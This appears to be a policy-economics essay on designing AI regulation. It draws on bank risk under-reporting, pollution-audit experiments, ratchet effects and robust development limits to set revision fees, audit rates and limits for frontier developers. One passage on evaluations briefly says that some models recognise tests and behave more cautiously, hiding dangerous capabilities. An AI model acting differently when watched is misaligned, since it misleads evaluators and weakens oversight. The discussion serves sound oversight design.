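Large banks calculate a figure called value at risk for their trading. At the usual 99 per cent level, they should lose more than this on only one trading day in a hundred. A lower figure means a lower capital requirement, so banks have a reason to understate it. Regulators count exceptions, the days when losses exceed the figure, and raise the requirement for banks that have too many.

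Such counts are weak evidence about any one bank. A bank with an accurate figure has an 11 per cent chance of five or more exceptions in 250 trading days, while a bank whose losses exceed its figure twice as often as they should has a 44 per cent chance of fewer than five. The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) noted this lack of statistical power when it asked for comments on an alternative called pre-commitment. Under pre-commitment, a bank would choose how much capital to hold against trading losses over a period of, for example, three or six months, and could choose a new amount for the next period. If it lost more than the chosen amount, it would face a penalty that increased with the excess loss, such as a fine, a higher capital requirement or restrictions on trading. Each bank would weigh the cost of holding more capital against the risk of a penalty,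 and the regulator would not need to approve a detailed risk model.

Like the revision fee, the penalty works only if the bank expects to be able to pay it. The Federal Reserve Board recognised that a bank might ignore a penalty it would face only when already insolvent, and asked whether to limit the scheme to well-capitalised banks. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) analysed how the penalty would interact with deposit insurance whose price does not depend on a bank's risk.

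Ten banks tried the scheme for four quarters, from October 1996 to September 1997. Their report, published in *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998), concluded that pre-commitment was a viable alternative to the existing rules. No bank lost more than the amount it had chosen, but this was weak evidence for the scheme because all ten made a profit in every quarter. Markets were fairly calm, and the profits included fees and dealing margins earned from customers. The banks generally chose much less capital than the existing rules would have required. They assumed that public disclosure would be the only penalty, and considered the choice of penalty the most important open question.

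*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations on 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. If a bank's 99 per cent value-at-risk figure is accurate, its losses should exceed that figure about 0.63 times a quarter. These exceptions averaged 0.54 a quarter over the whole period, but the average rose from 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 in 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis. The increase could have been due to bad luck, poor risk models or deliberate under-reporting.

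To separate these explanations, Begley and colleagues examined how many exceptions a bank had after its equity capital fell. Raising new capital is especially expensive at such times, so a bank gains more by understating its risk. They compared each bank with its own usual record, to allow for lasting differences in forecasting skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, to allow for market-wide shocks. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, about twice the average number. Bad luck or a consistently poor model would not produce this link between capital and exceptions.

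A bank's model might still have deteriorated just when its capital fell, so Begley and colleagues also examined a threshold in the rules. A bank that reaches five exceptions in a year faces extra compliance costs and a higher capital requirement, and it then has less to lose from a further exception. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, and the researchers think it unlikely that the quality of the banks' models changed so abruptly at that point. An AI regulator that imposed most of its penalty for the first false report could likewise weaken a developer's reason to be honest the next time.

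Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compare banks that share in the same loans and find that those with less capital report lower risk. Differences in the loans can't easily explain this, because the banks lend to the same borrower. An AI regulator could make a similar comparison by asking several evaluators to assess the same model and checking whether those with more to gain from its release consistently reported less danger.

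Begley and colleagues found that under-reporting was more strongly linked to low capital when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when accurate figures matter most. A developer that is short of money or racing to release a model may similarly care less about a later penalty. If it gives the penalty half its normal weight, the 40 in the audit formula becomes 20, and the audit rate needed at a fee of 6 doubles to 0.80. A regulator could plan to audit more often when developers are under such pressure.

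More inspection can also reduce the information available. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) considers a bank that can build several risk models and choose which to show its regulator. If the regulator monitors the bank to find the models it withheld, the bank produces less information. An AI developer that expected inspectors to read every internal test might likewise run fewer tests. Required tests would limit this, but the developer might still avoid exploratory work that could turn up something new.

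### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An audit also depends on the auditor's honesty. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Plants could choose an auditor known to be lenient, and they paid about 24,000 rupees on average, often less than it cost to take the required samples. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, to change this arrangement.

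The experiment covered 473 plants, of which 240 continued under the old rules. For each of the other 233, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

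Under the old rules, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, often just below it. The new rules reduced such reports by 80 per cent. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

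The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. Higher pay would achieve little without checks, because plants could still bribe auditors, and checks alone would be weak if auditors still relied on plants to rehire them.

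The results also show how badly a conflict of interest can weaken an audit. In an article quoted in Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing*, Greenstone reports that auditors under the old rules found 7 per cent of plants above the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent, so they detected at most 12 per cent of the violators. In the two-developer example, the regulator needs a detection rate of at least 40 per cent to support a fee of 6. If its auditors detected as little as these did, developers would still do better to hide bad news even if the regulator audited every "safe" report.

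An AI regulator could adopt all of these changes by assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be harder with only a few qualified evaluators, particularly if some also work for the developers. The second team could repeat a test exactly, because a saved copy of a model stays the same, whereas pollution varies from day to day.

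### AI evaluations as audits

Pollution auditors measure known substances by standard methods, whereas an AI evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot easily show that it lacks one. Evaluators who get a model to break into a secure system have shown that it can do so, but those who fail may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Drawing out a model's full abilities is called elicitation, and the model's developer usually has the most practice at it. Even a developer can risk underestimating its own model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

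Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and may behave more cautiously than in normal use. Like weak elicitation, this tends to make a model look safer than it is, which lowers the detection rate. If evaluators detect a dangerous capability only half the time, the regulator has to audit 80 per cent of "safe" reports when the fee is 6.

Repeating the test helps only if the second attempt can succeed where the first failed. Two independent evaluations that each detect a capability half the time will together detect it 75 per cent of the time. If both fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising the test, the rate stays at 50 per cent. A second team should therefore use different methods and, if possible, include tasks that resemble ordinary use.

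Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, also warn that evaluators may depend on payments from the developers they assess, and that models may have seen published test questions in training. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of developers, users, funders and regulators to see whether keeping the questions and their weighting secret would help. Secrecy narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weighting rewarded. The simulation measured user satisfaction, not danger, and they present it as a source of hypotheses, but it suggests that secret questions are of limited use if the test measures the wrong abilities.

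Evaluators with limited time must also choose what to check. Blattner and colleagues show that an audit tool that explains a model's average behaviour is generally less useful than one that targets the areas where the company and its regulator want different things. For a frontier developer, these areas would include capabilities that would delay a release, results just below a threshold and tests the developer chose to skip.

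A regulator could estimate the detection rate in the audit formula by giving evaluators models in which another team had hidden a dangerous capability, then counting how many of these capabilities they found. If they found 16 out of 20, the true rate would probably be between 56 and 94 per cent. At a fee of 6, the regulator would then need to audit between 42 and 71 per cent of "safe" reports. A rate near the top of this range would be wise, because capabilities that emerge in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

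## Whether regulator and developer will keep to the terms

So far we have assumed that the regulator does what it announced, and that a developer that owes the revision fee either pays it or risks an audit. In practice, a regulator that reads an honest claim of high risk may be tempted to use it against the developer's next model, and a developer that discovers bad news may prefer to leave the scheme.

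### The ratchet effect

Workers on piece rates have often suspected that their manager will cut the rate if they work fast. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. Economists call it the ratchet effect when people hold back information for fear that the recipient will use it to tighten later terms.

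In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm carries out a public project in each of two periods at a cost of θ − e, where θ is the firm's inefficiency, which never changes, and e is its effort to cut costs. The regulator sees only the total cost, reimburses it, and pays the firm a fee on top. As in Baron's case of a constant cost, a regulator that could bind itself would offer the same terms in both periods. Laffont and Tirole assume it cannot, for instance because one government cannot bind the next.

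Suppose an effort of e costs the firm e²/2, so the efficient effort is 1. Once the regulator knows θ, it sets a cost target of θ − 1 and pays a fee of 1/2, which leaves the firm no gain. But if the firm has passed itself off as slightly less efficient, with θ + d instead of θ, it gets an easier target that takes an effort of only 1 − d. It then gains d − d²/2, or 0.095 if d is 0.1. To get an honest answer in the first period, the regulator has to make honesty worth more to the efficient firm than lying, by at least this gain discounted by δ.

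The extra money then attracts the less efficient firm. It can meet the efficient firm's target once, take the higher fee and quit before the second period, when the target would be too hard for it. Let c be the efficient firm's first-period cost and c′ the other firm's. Adding the two conditions for honesty gives

c′ − c ≥ δ(1 − d/2).

The required gap stays well above zero even when the firms are nearly alike. With δ at 0.9 and d at 0.1, their costs must differ by at least 0.855, but their efficiency differs by only 0.1. Eleven possible firms evenly spaced between θ = 1 and θ = 2 would need costs spread over a range of 8.55. With a continuous range of firms, no first-period terms can separate them all. Laffont and Tirole also show that when the possible firms are similar enough, the regulator should either give nearly all of them the same cost target or use a much more complicated scheme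 in which very different firms still choose the same cost. Economists call this pooling, and it leaves the regulator knowing little more than it did before.

The problem remains when private information changes over time. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) studies a seller and a repeat buyer, and finds that the ratchet effect eliminates the gains from dynamic pricing, however persistent the buyer's private information is. If the regulator keeps its word, by contrast, the developer earns little rent from an early assessment that has little effect on later ones.

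A regulator can often learn about an AI developer's later models from the developer's early claim about one model. If the developer expects a dangerous capability because of a new training method, the regulator can infer that other models trained the same way will be risky.

### What the ratchet adds to the revision fee

In the two-developer example so far, a developer that claims high risk gives up only the lighter conditions. Suppose the claim also leads the regulator to restrict the developer's future models, costing the developer R in present value (in millions of dollars, as before). The pessimist now gains 3 + R − 0.5r by claiming low risk instead, so the revision fee r must be at least 2(3 + R). A higher fee also makes bad news more expensive to report, which raises the audit rate.

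| Future restrictions R | Lowest fee that separates the developers | Audit rate needed, perfect audit | Audit rate needed, 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 22 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 30 | 1.00 | impossible |

If R is 6, the regulator would have to audit 63 of the roughly 90 optimists with safe models, which would cost $252 million instead of $144 million. If R is above 12, no permitted penalty separates the two developers. The fee would have to exceed 30, and a developer with bad news would then rather be audited for certain than pay it.

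An advance charge could replace part of the fee. With R at 6, a charge of 6 and a fee of 6 separate the developers at an audit rate of 0.40. But the optimist would then lose 3.6 on average by claiming low risk, and would make that claim only because a high-risk claim costs 6. It would stay out of the scheme if it could.

### Experiments with planners and managers

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, tested the ratchet effect in China with students and with managers who had experienced it in their own work. Participants played firms and planners. An efficient firm that produced a lot revealed that it was efficient and could expect a tougher target. The stakes were five times higher in some sessions, and the instructions described the game as one between planners and managers in some sessions and used neutral terms in others.

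In theory, efficient firms should have hidden among inefficient ones from the start, but in the experiment they moved towards this gradually and never completely. The higher stakes significantly increased strategic play in the early rounds. Naming the planners and managers made the real managers play more strategically but had little effect on the students.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market without competition. These almost vanished when firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs. A frontier developer usually deals with one regulator in each country, which is closer to the case without competition. The developer also has far more at stake than any participant in an experiment, and its legal staff probably resemble the managers more than the students. The regulator should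 not assume that developers who make frank claims in the first year of a scheme will continue to do so.

### Screening without long-term promises

A regulator that cannot commit to ignoring what it learns can arrange to learn less. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) adapts the revelation principle to regulators that can commit only to the current period's rules. The developer still reports its assessment truthfully, but the mechanism passes only part of that information to the regulator. The design must also ensure that the regulator, given what it learns, wants to carry out the next step as planned.

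For example, suppose there are 100 optimists and 100 pessimists, and the regulator will restrict the future models of any group it believes is more than three-quarters pessimists. An independent evaluator receives the claims and places all the pessimists and 34 randomly chosen optimists under ordinary conditions, and the other 66 optimists under lighter ones. Pessimists make up just under 75 per cent of the group under ordinary conditions, so the regulator does not restrict it. R falls to zero and a fee of 6 is enough again. However, 34 optimists lose the lighter conditions they would otherwise have had, and the evaluator must never disclose who claimed what.

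A regulator might also keep its promises because it will need more information later. In *Turning the Ratchet* by Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024), a principal deals with a very large number of agents. If it breaks a promise to one, the others see this and nobody reveals anything more. When both sides are patient and the information is worth more than the rewards needed to get it, all the efficient agents eventually come forward, a few at a time. The principal rewards each one in the first few periods after disclosure, because promises about the distant future are harder to believe. It cannot pay the whole reward at once, because inefficient agents would then pose as efficient ones, take the money and quit.

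This arrangement breaks down when the group of patient agents is fixed and finite. After the last disclosure, the principal has nothing more to learn and stops giving rewards. The last agent therefore stays silent, which removes the principal's reason to reward the agent before, and so on back to the first. Ekmekci and colleagues expect the arrangement to work wherever new technology or new participants create a continuing need for information. There are only a few frontier developers, but they keep training new models by new methods.

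Developers may also be unsure how reliable a particular regulator is. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) examines this kind of uncertainty in a single deal, through the example of a company that borrows money and could default. A company that would lose assets worth 0.75 by defaulting can credibly promise interest of 50 per cent, while one with assets worth 0.24 can credibly promise only 20 per cent. If investors cannot see the assets, both companies offer 20 per cent. The safer company cannot gain by promising more, because the riskier one would copy the offer and default.

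A regulator would similarly gain nothing from good intentions that developers could not verify. Li concludes that disclosing more about a principal's reliability helps only if it rules out the worst case. Telling developers that regulators are reliable on average would therefore achieve little if developers still had to allow for the least reliable one. Li's model leaves out the repeated dealings that keep the principal honest in *Turning the Ratchet*.

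Some kinds of screening hardly depend on promises. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) finds that a data broker loses nothing from being unable to commit if it can offer a full menu and complete every sale on the first day. Deb, Pai and Said's test, which judges forecasters by a single prediction, also works without commitment. A regulator could likewise settle immediately how deeply to test the current model, but it cannot settle how it will treat models that nobody has designed yet.

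Pooling can occur even when developers trust the regulator. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) shows that a principal that keeps every promise may still do best to treat different agents alike when only the agent knows whether and when a finding has arrived. Distrust is also less harmful when inaction has innocent explanations. *Dynamic Screening of Buyers With Heterogeneous Purchase Frequency* (2026) finds a milder ratchet effect when buyers differ in how often they need to buy, since a buyer who doesn't buy may not need anything. Similarly, a developer that makes no low-risk claim may have no model in training.

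### The right to walk away

Developers already revise their own safety policies, and they may not feel bound by an early claim either. European law similarly lets online shoppers back out of a purchase by returning it within two weeks for a full refund. In *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, Krähmer and Strausz (2014) show that this right removes the seller's gain from asking buyers to choose between contracts early. The seller cannot keep an advance payment from a buyer who withdraws, so it does best to charge everyone the single price a shop would charge customers who had already inspected the goods. The right hurts sellers and can also hurt buyers, because the single price may prevent more worthwhile sales than the choice of contracts did.

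A single contract is still best if the seller can keep only a small deposit, but offering a choice becomes profitable again once the deposit is large enough. In the airline example, the airline would have to keep at least $400 of the $600 fare to stop business travellers from buying the leisure ticket. *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints* (Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub, 2018) identifies other cases in which early choices remain worthwhile even though buyers can walk away. Its motivating example is online advertising, where publishers often charge no advance fee.

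Krähmer and Strausz stress that the seller could still separate its buyers but would lose money doing it. A regulator that mainly wants information might accept that loss. Instead of charging a fee of $6 million, it could pay $6 million to every developer that claims high risk and to every low-risk claimant whose model turns out to be safe. The pessimist would again be indifferent between the two claims, and the optimist would prefer to claim low risk. For 100 developers of each kind, this would cost about $1.14 billion.

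A developer can escape the terms by releasing its model in another country or by letting the company that owns it go bankrupt. Suppose leaving costs it 12 in lost business. A developer that has bad news but claimed low risk would pay 16 if it stayed (10 for safeguards plus the fee of 6), so it leaves. Leaving costs only 2 more than the safeguards, so the fee is effectively 2, and both developers claim low risk.

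The regulator can fix this by collecting the 6 in advance as a deposit and returning it only if the model proves safe. A developer with a dangerous model then loses the 6 whether it stays or leaves, so it stays, because safeguards cost 10 and leaving costs 12. If leaving cost only 8, the deposit would still keep the early claims honest, but the developer would leave and release the dangerous model without the safeguards. The regulator therefore needs some control over what the developer would lose by leaving, such as access to customers or computing power. Krähmer and Strausz note that deposits are common in procurement but that suppliers short of cash cannot post large ones.

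If the fee is due only on release, a developer with bad news can also postpone the release and keep using its model internally. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a fee of 6 paid two years late is worth only 4.96, so the pessimist again gains by claiming low risk. The regulator could prevent this by setting a date for the update that does not depend on the release.

### Europe's postponed deadline

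The rules may also change while a developer delays. Most of the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, EU legislators signed an amendment on 8 July that took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start. The National Law Review reports that the amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems, and also gave AI in products such as medical devices more time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

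The EU's postponement shows why a developer might doubt that a fee will still apply when it falls due. It was not an example of the ratchet effect, because the EU relaxed its terms and was not responding to any one company's disclosures. The postponed duties were also not aimed mainly at the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. If a developer sees an even chance that a postponement will let it escape the fee, a fee of 6 deters it no more than a certain fee of 3. The regulator would have to double the fee to 12 and, once the fee applied, audit 55 per cent of "safe" reports instead of 40.

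### Keeping promises and acting on new danger

A regulator should not bind itself completely, because it must be free to act if researchers find a new way to get weapon designs out of a model that has already qualified for lighter conditions. It can keep this freedom without causing a ratchet effect, which arises only if a developer is worse off for having made an honest claim. The regulator could promise that a high-risk claim will never in itself lead to restrictions on later models, while remaining free to restrict any model that an audit, an incident or an outside researcher shows to be dangerous.

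Suppose the restrictions worth 6 are imposed when a dangerous capability is verified instead of when a developer makes a high-risk claim. They no longer affect the choice between early claims, so a fee of 6 separates the developers again. Reporting the capability costs a low-risk claimant 22, including the safeguards and the fee, and the audit rate is 0.55 instead of 0.70. The restrictions also apply only to developers whose models turned out to be dangerous.

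This promise is hard to keep if the claim reveals a danger that nobody else would have found. The regulator could then impose the restrictions and pay the developer 6 in compensation. As in *Turning the Ratchet*, it should pay soon after the disclosure, while the promise is still believable. But if leaving is easy, even an optimistic developer might claim high risk, take the 6 and leave. Spreading the payment over the period of the restrictions would reduce this temptation, but the developer would have to trust the regulator for longer.

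A legislature could write such promises into a statute to make them believable. An agency cannot change a statute by itself, but the EU's amendment shows that legislators can change one within days of a deadline. A statute is also slow to adapt to new dangers, so it is better suited to rules that should rarely change, such as the fee schedule and the permitted uses of early claims, than to the details of safety tests.

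A legal limit on how the regulator may use disclosures deals with the ratchet effect more directly, but is difficult to enforce. Officials who have read a high-risk claim may look for another reason to impose the restrictions they have in mind. The law could require them to show that their evidence came from elsewhere, or it could have an evaluator hold the claims, as in the example with 134 developers. Even an imperfect limit would help. If it cut R from 6 to 3, the fee would fall from 18 to 12 and the audit rate from 0.70 to 0.55.

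An automatic trigger leaves less to the regulator's discretion. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start once standards and guidelines were ready, and no later than set dates in 2027 and 2028. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that legislators chose fixed dates instead, hoping to make the rules clearer and more predictable. Companies could not have known when the standards would be ready, and EU policymakers had some influence over the timing. The result of an independent audit would be a better trigger, because neither the regulator nor the developer should be able to control it.

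No trigger covers a danger that its designers failed to foresee, so the regulator would still need an emergency power. The law could let the regulator restrict a model immediately on new evidence, but not raise the developer's revision fee or cite the early claim against the developer. A developer that had claimed high risk would then have no more reason to fear the emergency power than one that had claimed low risk.

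## When the regulator does not know what developers may learn

In the two-developer example, the regulator knew that the pessimist's chance of producing a dangerous capability was 0.5. A real AI regulator would have little evidence for such a number, because there are few frontier developers and few models that resemble each other. If it had records of ten comparable models, and three had the capability, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent.

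There are no records of the worst outcomes. If developers had released twenty models without a catastrophe, the risk from each could still be as high as 14 per cent. Expert forecasts cannot replace the missing records, because experts disagree too much. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a forecasting study on extreme risks from AI in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates differed by a factor of about 100. The type process is even harder to estimate, because it also covers when developers find out that a model is dangerous and how sure they are by then.

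### A fee based on the wrong number

The $6 million revision fee assumes that the pessimist has a 0.5 chance of paying it. If the true chance is 0.2, the pessimist expects to gain $1.8 million (3 − 0.2 × 6) by claiming low risk. Both developers then claim low risk, so the regulator cannot tell them apart by their early claims.

| Pessimist's true chance | Its gain from claiming low risk at a fee of 6 | Lowest fee that separates the developers | Audit rate needed at that fee |
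|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 15 | 0.63 |
| 0.12 | 2.3 | 25 | 0.88 |

The regulator could charge a fee of 15 as a precaution, which works for any pessimist with a chance of 0.2 or more. For 100 optimists, this raises the cost of auditing "safe" reports from $144 million to $225 million. But setting a high fee also requires guessing developers' chances. At a fee of 25, an optimist whose chance is 0.15 instead of 0.1 would expect to lose 0.75 by claiming low risk, so nobody would make the claim.

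The regulator may not notice its mistake. If every developer claims low risk, either the fee is too low or they are all optimists, and with so few developers both explanations are plausible.

### A fixed charge and a hard limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator can guarantee without knowing what a developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a developer takes it to some level l, which could stand for the size of a model or how widely people use it. Development is irreversible, since nobody can unlearn how to build something. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the chance of harm. The developer then learns privately as it proceeds and decides when to stop. Whatever the developer believes, it wants to go at least as far as a regulator with the same belief would, for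 instance because other people bear part of the harm.

The regulator announces a schedule of payments that depends only on the level at which the developer stops. It cannot base payments on whether the technology turns out to be harmful, because this may become clear only much later, or the developer may be unable to pay. For each schedule, the regulator works out which way of learning would leave it worst off. A schedule is learning-robust if its worst case is at least as good as any other schedule's.

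Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a very simple schedule achieves this. The developer pays a fixed charge to take part, pays nothing more up to a limit L*, and may not go beyond it. Let U(l) and V(l) be what the developer and the public expect from level l at the initial estimate of harm. The limit is the level that maximises

U(l) − U(0) + V(l),

and the charge is U(L*) − U(0), the most that a developer expecting to learn nothing would pay. The developer's gain counts towards the limit because the regulator collects it through the charge.

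For example, suppose both sides put the chance of harm at 20 per cent. For each unit of development, the developer gains 1 if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. The public gains and loses the same amounts, but loses a further 0.15l² if the technology is harmful. Then U(l) is 0.6l and V(l) is 0.6l − 0.03l². Their sum is largest at l = 20, so the limit is 20 and the charge is 12. A regulator that attached no value to revenue would set the limit at 10, where V(l) alone is largest.

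The table compares this rule with a tax of 0.7 on each unit and with no rule, assuming development can reach up to 100 units. The figures are the public's average payoff, including any charge or tax.

| What the developer learns at the start | No rule | Tax of 0.7 per unit | Charge of 12, limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −240 | 0 | 12 |
| Whether the technology is harmful | 80 | 136 | 28 |
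| Either that it is harmful or that the chance of harm is 14% | −128 | −63 | 18 |

With the charge and limit, the public's expected payoff is never below 12. If the developer stops early, a regulator with the same belief would have stopped no later, so the public is at least as well off as if the developer had continued to the limit. If the developer reaches the limit, the public's payoff depends on the chance of harm at that point. This chance may be higher or lower than 20 per cent, but it averages 20 per cent over everything the developer might have learned. Learning therefore cannot lower the public's expected payoff. No other schedule can guarantee more than 12, because the developer might learn nothing, and 12 is the most the regulator could get in that case.

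The charge has to be a fixed sum so that it does not affect when the developer stops. Once the developer has paid it, the decision to continue depends only on what the developer expects from further development. If the regulator instead spread the 12 over the 20 units as a tax of 0.6 each, a developer whose estimate of harm rose from 20 to 21 per cent would stop at once, although a regulator with the same estimate would want about nine units.

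Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a charge and limit remain optimal if the developer decides how much to spend on learning and the regulator does not know what learning costs. They remain optimal even if the regulator is also unsure how much the developer gains from development. The regulator then chooses the limit with the highest worst-case combined gain.

### No disaster yet

The limit protects the public against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer is confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same belief would stop. Suppose the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful and, if it is harmful, each unit of development has a 1 per cent chance of producing a warning sign. After 20 units without a warning, the chance of harm has fallen to 17 per cent, and the developer wants to carry on. A regulator that also put the chance at 17 per cent would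 have stopped at 13 units.

A tax on each unit does not solve this. At a rate of 0.7, the developer continues only if it puts the chance of harm below 15 per cent. But if an early test lowers its estimate to 14 per cent, it has no reason to stop later unless it learns something new. The public then loses 63 on average if development can reach 100 units, and about 18,200 if it can reach 1,000. With a higher tax, the test result must be more favourable for the developer to continue, but at any rate below 1, some result would keep it going indefinitely. At a rate of 1 or more, it never starts.

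Koh and Sanguanmoo also identify the worst way for a developer to learn under a range of such taxes. The developer learns nothing at first, and then bad news arrives just often enough that the developer is willing to continue when it hears none. This can be disastrous even if the developer is risk-averse. In one of their examples, the probability that a developer is still pursuing a harmful technology falls exponentially as the level rises, at twice the developer's rate of risk aversion. The public's loss grows exponentially at the public's rate of risk aversion. If the public is more than twice as risk-averse as the developer, the loss grows faster than the probability falls, and the expected damage is unbounded.

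Koh and Sanguanmoo think this kind of learning is natural when harms are rare and extreme, as with engineered pandemics or financial crashes. Each month without harm is then weak evidence of safety. A tax that rises steeply enough with the level would also prevent unlimited losses, and a hard limit is the extreme case of such a tax.

If the regulator can verify harm afterwards, it can make the developer liable for it, but only up to what the developer can pay. In the example, suppose the developer must pay for the public's additional loss of 0.15l², up to a ceiling of 40, which the liability reaches at about 16 units. Up to that point, the developer bears the full loss and makes the same choices as the regulator would. Beyond it, further development adds nothing to the liability. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, the developer expects to gain 3 by stopping at 10 units and 52 by going on to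 100. Adding a limit of 16 units would remove this incentive to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that capped liability reduces the conflict between the two sides without eliminating it, and they leave the best combination of liability and charges to future work.

### A limit that moves

A fixed limit suits a regulator that learns nothing while development continues. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator that does learn should move the limit as its own estimate changes, while still assuming the worst about anything further the developer may know.

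Suppose an independent test after 10 units will leave the regulator's estimate of harm at either 10 or 30 per cent, with equal probability. If the estimate is 10 per cent, the regulator raises the limit to 53 units. If it is 30 per cent, the regulator would have preferred to stop at about 9 units, so it halts development immediately. The guarantee rises from 12 to 23, and the charge, which the regulator still sets at the start, also rises to about 23.

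Only the regulator's own evidence should change the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if payments cannot depend on whether the technology was harmful, asking the developer for reports cannot raise the guarantee, because the developer may learn nothing and so have nothing to report. In the three-step proposal, an audit could therefore still change the limit, but the developer's early claim and its own revision of that claim would not help set it.

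Reports can still be useful, because the proof concerns only the worst case. For example, a regulator could use early claims to decide which models to test first. If it set the wrong revision fee, it would learn less from the claims, but no developer could use them to get past the limit.

The limit still depends on the initial estimate of harm, which Koh and Sanguanmoo assume both sides share. In the example, an estimate of 20 per cent gives a limit of 20 units, 2 per cent gives 320 and 0.2 per cent gives 3,320. Experts disagree by a factor of a hundred about this kind of estimate, so planning for every way the developer might learn leaves much of the regulator's uncertainty unresolved.

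The regulator also needs a level it can measure. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that for AI this could be the number of operations used in training. A developer might get around a limit on operations by shifting them from pretraining to reinforcement learning, where Epoch AI found that each operation added far more capability. Limits on the number of users, or on what a model may do without supervision, might be harder to evade.

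Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their robust rule to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules within set boundaries. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had introduced sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. A sandbox resembles the robust rule only if its boundary is firm and officials move it in response to their own evidence.

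### Rules that still use what developers know

Other researchers discard less of the developer's information but make different assumptions. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* does not assume a distribution over developers. The regulator sees only how a model performs on a sample of tests, and offers a set of licences that each specify how much the developer may earn for each possible result. The licences are meant to ensure that a developer expects to profit from entering the market if and only if its model is compliant.

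With a single standard, this can be easy. Suppose entry costs 9 and the regulator runs one randomly chosen test. A developer that passes may earn 10, and one that fails earns nothing. If a model fails a share f of all possible tests, its developer expects to gain

10(1 − f) − 9 = 1 − 10f,

which is positive only if f is below 10 per cent. The regulator does not need to know how many developers are above or below that line.

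The cut-off set by a revision fee, which is 20 per cent at a fee of 15, does not depend on the other developers either. If the regulator bases the fee on the highest risk it would accept under lighter conditions, it no longer has to guess the pessimist's number. It may find that every developer is on the same side of the cut-off, but it will know what their claims mean. It still needs to know what the lighter conditions are worth to developers.

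Several standards at once can make the task impossible. Suppose a model must fail fewer than 10 per cent of tests on hacking and fewer than 10 per cent on biology. One model fails 12 per cent of the hacking tests and none on biology, and another does the reverse, so neither complies. But a developer that sends half its users to each model has a combined service that fails 6 per cent of each kind of test and meets both standards. The combined service's expected earnings from any licence are the average of what the two models would earn separately. If neither model can profit alone, the combined service can't profit either, and neither can an honest developer whose single model has the same failure rates.

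The general condition is that any random mixture of non-compliant results must also be non-compliant. Together with a technical requirement about boundaries, this makes the non-compliant results a credal set. A regulator whose rules do not meet the condition can make them stricter until they do. In this example, it could reject any model whose two failure rates add up to 10 per cent or more. That would exclude every non-compliant model, but also the honest developer whose failure rates are both 6 per cent. The approach also assumes that developers are rational and know their own failure rates, so it covers a single decision to enter and leaves out what they learn later.

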